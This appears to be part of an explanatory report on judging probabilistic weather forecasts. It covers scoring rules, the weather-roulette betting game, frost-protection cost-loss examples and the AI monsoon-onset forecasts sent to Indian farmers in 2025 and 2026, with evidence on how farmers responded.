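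The temperature data were daily averages for the Netherlands from February 2003 to January 2023. Six statistical models produced forecasts one and three days ahead, each refitted on a moving window of eight years. Each model paired one of three ways of letting the spread vary over time with either a normal or a Student's t distribution. A procedure then eliminated models until it could no longer reject equal skill among the remaining ones at the 90 per cent confidence level. A score that distinguishes well between forecasts should leave few models.

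The researchers did this for high temperatures and for temperatures near 18 °C, which suit the growth of potatoes and other tubers. The table shows averages over several thresholds and four underlying scores, including the log score and CRPS. A ratio above 1 means more models survived with the conditional score than with the censored one. The last column is for a conditional score plus a log score for the probability that the temperature falls in the region of interest.

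| Temperatures of interest | Days ahead | Cases with fewer survivors under censoring | Ratio of survivors | Ratio with added log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 58% | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| High | 3 | 46% | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| Near 18 °C | 1 | 58% | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| Near 18 °C | 3 | 58% | 1.58 | 1.00 |

With real data, nobody knows which models should have stayed on the list, so a short list is weaker evidence of power than a simulation. The two agree, however. The last column suggests that censoring's advantage comes at least partly from accounting for how probable the region was. When the conditional score also accounts for this, the advantage shrinks for forecasts one day ahead and disappears at three days.

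## What a better score is worth to a forecast user

The difference in log-likelihood between two forecasts is exactly what the better-scoring one is worth to someone who bets on the weather every day, at odds based on the other forecast, and always stakes everything won so far. Most people use forecasts differently, and a forecast with a better score can be worth less to them.

### Betting at a rival's odds

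Suppose a betting house forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain and offers odds equal to the inverse of its probabilities. Each pound bet on rain returns 1/0.3 = 3.33 pounds if it rains, and each pound bet on no rain returns 1/0.7 = 1.43 pounds if it stays dry. A bettor whose own forecast is 50 per cent splits 100 pounds equally between the two bets, and ends up with 166.67 pounds after a wet day or 71.43 pounds after a dry one.

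In general, the bettor puts a fraction $p(y)$ of the money on each outcome $y$ and the house pays $1/q(y)$, so the day's outcome multiplies the money by $p(y)/q(y)$. If $W_0$ is the starting sum and $W_N$ the sum after $N$ days, then

$$\frac1N\ln\frac{W_N}{W_0}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left[\ln p_n(y_n)-\ln q_n(y_n)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the bettor's average log-likelihood minus the house's. If rain falls on half of such days, the bettor's average is 0.087 nats a day higher than the house's, and the money grows by 9.1 per cent a day in the long run. If the house's 30 per cent is correct, the bettor's average is 0.082 nats a day lower, and the money shrinks by 7.9 per cent a day.

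Spreading the money in proportion to the probabilities gives the fastest long-run growth. A bettor who believes the probabilities are $p(y)$ and puts a fraction $b(y)$ on each outcome expects log growth of $\sum_y p(y)\ln[b(y)/q(y)]$. The KL inequality implies that this is highest when $b=p$, whatever the odds. Gamblers call this strategy Kelly betting, after the physicist John Kelly.

Someone who cared only about the expected winnings from a single bet would put all 100 pounds on rain. The expected result is 167 pounds, compared with 119 from splitting the money, but the bettor would lose everything on the first dry day. A Kelly bettor whose forecast gets a log-likelihood of minus infinity is also bankrupt, because they put no money on the outcome that occurred.

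An additional forecast that raises the bettor's average log-likelihood by 0.01 nats a day is worth up to about 1 per cent of the bettor's money each day. Real bookmakers take a cut, however. If the bookmaker paid 5 per cent less than the odds above, a bettor who still staked everything would need a log-likelihood lead of 0.051 nats a day to break even.

### Weather roulette

Smith, Broecker and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Information-rich Forecasts*, used this game, which they called weather roulette, to compare ECMWF's forecasts of the temperature at London's Heathrow Airport. They turned ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast into a probability distribution by adding the spread of its past errors, and did much the same with the ensemble. They fitted the distributions to data from 2002 and 2003 and played the game on data from 2004.

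Bets based on the high-resolution forecast won money against bets based on climatology at lead times up to at least 10 days, and bets based on the ensemble won money against bets based on the high-resolution forecast in the medium range. When Smith and colleagues combined the two forecasts in the best proportions, the high-resolution forecast received about as much weight in the second week as a single ensemble member. They also found useful information in the ensemble beyond its mean and variance, which a score like Dawid–Sebastiani would not capture.

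They reported winnings as an effective daily interest rate, $e^{\Delta}-1$, where $\Delta$ is the average lead in nats, because total returns would be very large. At 10 per cent a day, equivalent to a lead of 0.095 nats, money multiplies by about $10^{15}$ in a year. Swapping which forecaster plays the house only reverses the sign of $\Delta$.

*Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette* (Hagedorn and Smith, 2009) presents the game as a way for weather services to explain their skill to people for whom "bits of information" mean little. It describes two variants, one of which directly reflects a proper local score, and applies them to ECMWF forecasts. Bröcker and Smith trace the log score's first use in connection with weather to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with it.

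### A user who must decide whether to protect

Most forecast users don't reinvest their winnings. A fruit grower, for example, may have to decide each evening whether to pay 0.1 for protection against a frost that would otherwise cause a loss of 1. If the probability of frost is $p$, the expected loss without protection is also $p$, so the grower should pay for protection whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

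Two kinds of day are equally common, with true frost risks of 0.05 and 0.25. Forecast A gives 0.08 and 0.12 for them, and forecast B gives 0.11 and 0.25. The table shows what the grower does with each forecast and the average cost.

| True risk | Forecast A | Decision with A | Cost with A | Forecast B | Decision with B | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | Don't protect | 0.050 | 0.11 | Protect | 0.100 |
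| 0.25 | 0.12 | Protect | 0.100 | 0.25 | Protect | 0.100 |
| Average | | | 0.075 | | | 0.100 |

On a day with true risk $r$, the expected log-likelihood of a forecast $p$ is $r\ln p+(1-r)\ln(1-p)$. For A, the values are −0.2055 on low-risk days and −0.6259 on high-risk days, an average of −0.4157. For B, they are −0.2211 and −0.5623, an average of −0.3917. B scores 0.024 nats better, although it costs the grower a third more. B also has the better Brier score, 0.119 against A's 0.126.

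B is exactly right on high-risk days and only 0.06 too high on low-risk days, but that error puts its low-risk forecast above the grower's threshold of 0.1. A's error on high-risk days is more than twice as large but doesn't change the decision. A grower with no forecast, who knows only that the average risk is 0.15, would protect every day and pay 0.100. B scores 0.031 nats better than a climatological forecast of 0.15 but saves this grower nothing, while A scores only 0.007 nats better and saves as much as knowing the true risks would.

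Growers with a long record of B's forecasts could avoid the problem. They would notice that frost follows a forecast of 0.11 only 5 per cent of the time, stop protecting on those days, and pay 0.075. Both forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly, so they differ only in calibration.

Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist's classic account of how a good score differs from a useful forecast, distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, quality is agreement between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions. Held-out log-likelihood measures quality. Murphy noted that value is nonlinearly related to quality, and that when a single measure is used to represent all aspects of quality, value may not rise as that measure improves.

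### Which users a score represents

The result depends on what protection costs. The next table gives the average expense for five users who each risk a loss of 1.

| Cost of protection | No forecast | Forecast A | Forecast B | True risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 0.13 | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
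| 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

A is better than B for users whose protection costs between 0.08 and 0.11, and B is better between 0.12 and 0.25. The choice makes no difference to anyone else. For the user who pays 0.13, A is worse than no forecast, because they would never protect if they followed it.

A proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up the expenses of many such users. Compare a user whose protection costs $c$ with someone who knows the outcome in advance and pays $c$ only when frost is coming. If frost occurs and the forecast $p$ was below $c$, the user didn't protect and loses $1-c$ more than necessary. If there is no frost and $p$ was above $c$, the user has wasted $c$. Give the users with cost $c$ a weight $w(c)$, and the total extra expense is

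$$\int_p^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if frost occurs},\qquad \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

The true probability minimises every user's expected expense, so it also minimises the expected total. Any non-negative weights that keep the totals finite therefore give a proper score. With $w(c)=2$, the two integrals are $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score, and with $w(c)=1/[c(1-c)]$ they are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is the log score.

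The Brier score therefore gives every cost the same weight, while the log score gives the most weight to users whose protection costs either very little or nearly as much as the loss. The log score gives a user at $c=0.1$ 2.8 times as much weight as one at $c=0.5$, rising to 25 times at 0.01 and 250 times at 0.001. The total weight near zero is infinite. If a forecast gives frost a probability of zero, nobody pays for protection, so the weighted expense is infinite if frost occurs.

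B's lead over A is 0.024 nats. Users with costs between 0.12 and 0.25 contribute a gain of 0.032 nats, which outweighs a loss of 0.008 from users with costs between 0.08 and 0.11. The fruit grower is in the second group.

CRPS, the main measure on the scorecards for global AI models, is the Brier score for exceeding a temperature, added up over all temperatures. It gives equal weight to every cost and to every degree, including temperatures that affect nobody's decisions. That may suit a weather service that knows nothing about its users. If the service knows the threshold that matters to most of them, it can calculate their average expense at that threshold. The log score's emphasis on small probabilities is better suited to users who can cheaply prevent an enormous loss, such as dam operators.

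### Choosing a forecast for Indian farmers

A forecast also has to predict what its user needs to know. Smith and colleagues illustrated this with three statisticians who can't swim and want to cross a river. Each has a forecast of the river's depth that shows they would drown, and they foolishly base their decision on the average of the three. The river turns out to be shallow, but they needed to know more than its depth to cross safely.

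In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent text messages about the coming monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The researchers who produced the forecasts, many of them at the University of Chicago, began with the farmers' decision about when to sow. Seeds that sprout in an early burst of rain may die in the dry spell that follows. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) therefore used an agricultural definition of the monsoon's local onset: the first five-day wet spell after 1 April with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell at that place, provided that no 10-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days.

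Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on past seasons. They started forecasts twice a week from May onwards, instead of a few days before each known onset, so the models could raise false alarms. They measured the average error in days and counted false alarms and missed onsets. A farmer who plants on a false alarm may lose the whole crop, and a farmer without savings may care more about that risk than about an average error of a few days.

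No model was best on every measure in every region. Over lead times of up to 30 days, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score than Google's NeuralGCM, but it was worse than NeuralGCM, and even climatology, at giving higher probabilities to the periods when onset occurred. The researchers chose NeuralGCM and AIFS, an ECMWF AI model that gives a single forecast, partly for practical reasons. GenCast had done well, but it needed about 100 times as much computation as the other AI models, too much to test it quickly on many past seasons.

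### What the farmer already knows

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that, if a forecast is calibrated, no farmer does worse on average by receiving the probabilities instead of a yes-or-no message based on them. A single message such as "onset is not expected" can't suit every farmer, because a 30 per cent chance of a false start to the monsoon may be too high for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one with a job outside farming.

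Some farmers will take the probabilities at face value. Aitken and colleagues showed that these farmers won't lose on average if the forecast is calibrated and includes everything they already know. Forecast A in the frost example isn't calibrated, and it harmed the user who paid 0.13.

Farmers know whether the monsoon has already arrived, but ordinary climatology doesn't account for this. In one area of central India, the historical record gives a 9 per cent chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't come by that date, the chance is 42 per cent. When onset does occur that week, a model that gave it 42 per cent beats ordinary climatology by 1.54 nats without giving the farmer any new information. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a baseline that updates the historical probabilities as the season goes on, and required forecasts to beat that baseline before farmers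 received them.

NeuralGCM didn't meet this standard on its own beyond the first week, even after correction for its overconfidence. The final forecast combined both AI models' rainfall forecasts with the updated baseline in a multinomial logistic regression, which gave a probability of onset for each of the next four weeks and for any time after that. Statisticians normally fit such regressions by maximum likelihood, so the researchers probably used likelihood to build the forecast, even though they judged it by other measures.

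The combination also solved a problem with the definition of onset. A forecast of onset 15 days ahead would need 45 days of rainfall forecasts to rule out a later dry spell, and the AI models can't forecast rainfall accurately that far ahead. The regression instead gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when wet spells usually mark the true onset.

Aitken and colleagues used three measures, including the Brier score, which evaluates the probability for each week separately, and the ranked probability score, a version of CRPS for ordered categories. Unlike the Brier and log scores, the ranked probability score gives more credit to forecasts that put probability close to the correct week. This matters to a farmer about to sow, because being one week out is usually less harmful than being two weeks out.

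The third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen week with an onset had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen week without one. It does not measure calibration, so forecasts A and B in the frost example would score the same. The table compares the combined forecast with ordinary climatology over all four weeks.

| Measure | 2000–2024 | 2025 |
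|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5–10% better | About 20% better |
| Ranked probability score | 20–25% better | About 20% better |
| AUC | 3–5 percentage points higher | 20 points higher |

The forecast was most skilful in the first week, when its Brier score for 2000–2024 was about 25 per cent better than ordinary climatology's but only about 15 per cent better than the updated baseline's. The second figure is closer to what a farmer gained. The researchers fitted the regression for each year to data from the other years, but the AI models had trained on many of the years being tested, which could make them look more skilful than they are. In a test on 1965–1978, before the AI models' training data began, the gains were smaller and the forecast beat the updated baseline only up to three weeks ahead.

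In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and on 29 May it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues ran each AI model from conditions on 20 May, and each predicted both the early rain and the long dry spell after it. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year, and its lead over climatology grew because climatology did badly. One season is weak evidence, since the same pause affected much of the country. Messages went out for only 28 areas, each about 200 km across, and in seven of them the agricultural onset had come before the first message.

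### What farmers did with the forecasts

Aitken and colleagues advise against relying on harvests or profits to judge such a programme. Suppose a forecast gives a flood an 80 per cent chance and the flood doesn't come. Every farmer who took precautions will have lost money because of the forecast, even in a trial with a million farmers, although the precautions were sensible. A cautious farmer may also respond to a risk of drought by buying hardier seed with a lower average yield, and be better off despite a lower expected income.

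They propose counting changed decisions instead. If a forecast is calibrated and includes what farmers already know, and the farmers understand it, the number who change a decision is, on average, no greater than the number who can expect to benefit. The count works for the fruit grower who pays 0.1 for protection. Forecast A changes the grower's decision on half of all days and saves money, while forecast B never changes it and so saves nothing. But A also leads the user who pays 0.13 to change decisions for the worse, so the count is meaningful only after the forecast has passed a calibration test.

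The best evidence on farmers' decisions comes from an earlier randomised trial in the southern state of Telangana. According to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast suggested planted more land, added new crops and spent 34 per cent more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season adjusted in the opposite direction. This is what one would expect if farmers were updating their beliefs and not simply gaining confidence.

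Evidence on what farmers gained is weaker. In *The rains are coming*, Marcou (2026) reports an average productivity increase of 22 per cent from what is apparently the same trial, but doesn't explain how the researchers measured it. EPIC India cites a World Bank report that puts net savings for some Telangana farmers at up to 560 dollars each, but a maximum doesn't show what a typical farmer saved.

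For the 2025 programme, call centres surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. A minister told parliament that 31 to 52 per cent had changed their planting decisions, mainly about when to prepare the land and sow (IANS, *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*). The surveys covered farmers in areas that had received the forecasts, so they can't show how many would have made the same changes after watching the sky or talking to neighbours.

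PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a trial record from the non-profit that helped write the messages, describes a randomised comparison in the eastern state of Odisha. A survey covered 1,007 farmers in blocks (subdivisions of districts) that received voice calls as well as texts, and 1,051 in blocks that received only texts. Its questions covered planting choices, crop losses, and whether farmers remembered and understood the forecast. Because both groups were in areas that received texts, the comparison measures the benefit of adding a call, not the benefit of the forecast itself.

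In 2026 India's weather service introduced its own model, which combines physics-based forecasts with AI. Every Wednesday it issues probabilities of the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead. A minister put the model's margin of error at about four days, according to Outlook Business. A farmer can't learn from that figure alone how often the model raises a false alarm or whether its probabilities are calibrated. By August 2026, AI-based weather advice was reaching more than 52.8 million Indian farmers, but the government had not yet comprehensively assessed how its AI services had affected farming (IndiAgri, *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact*, 2026).
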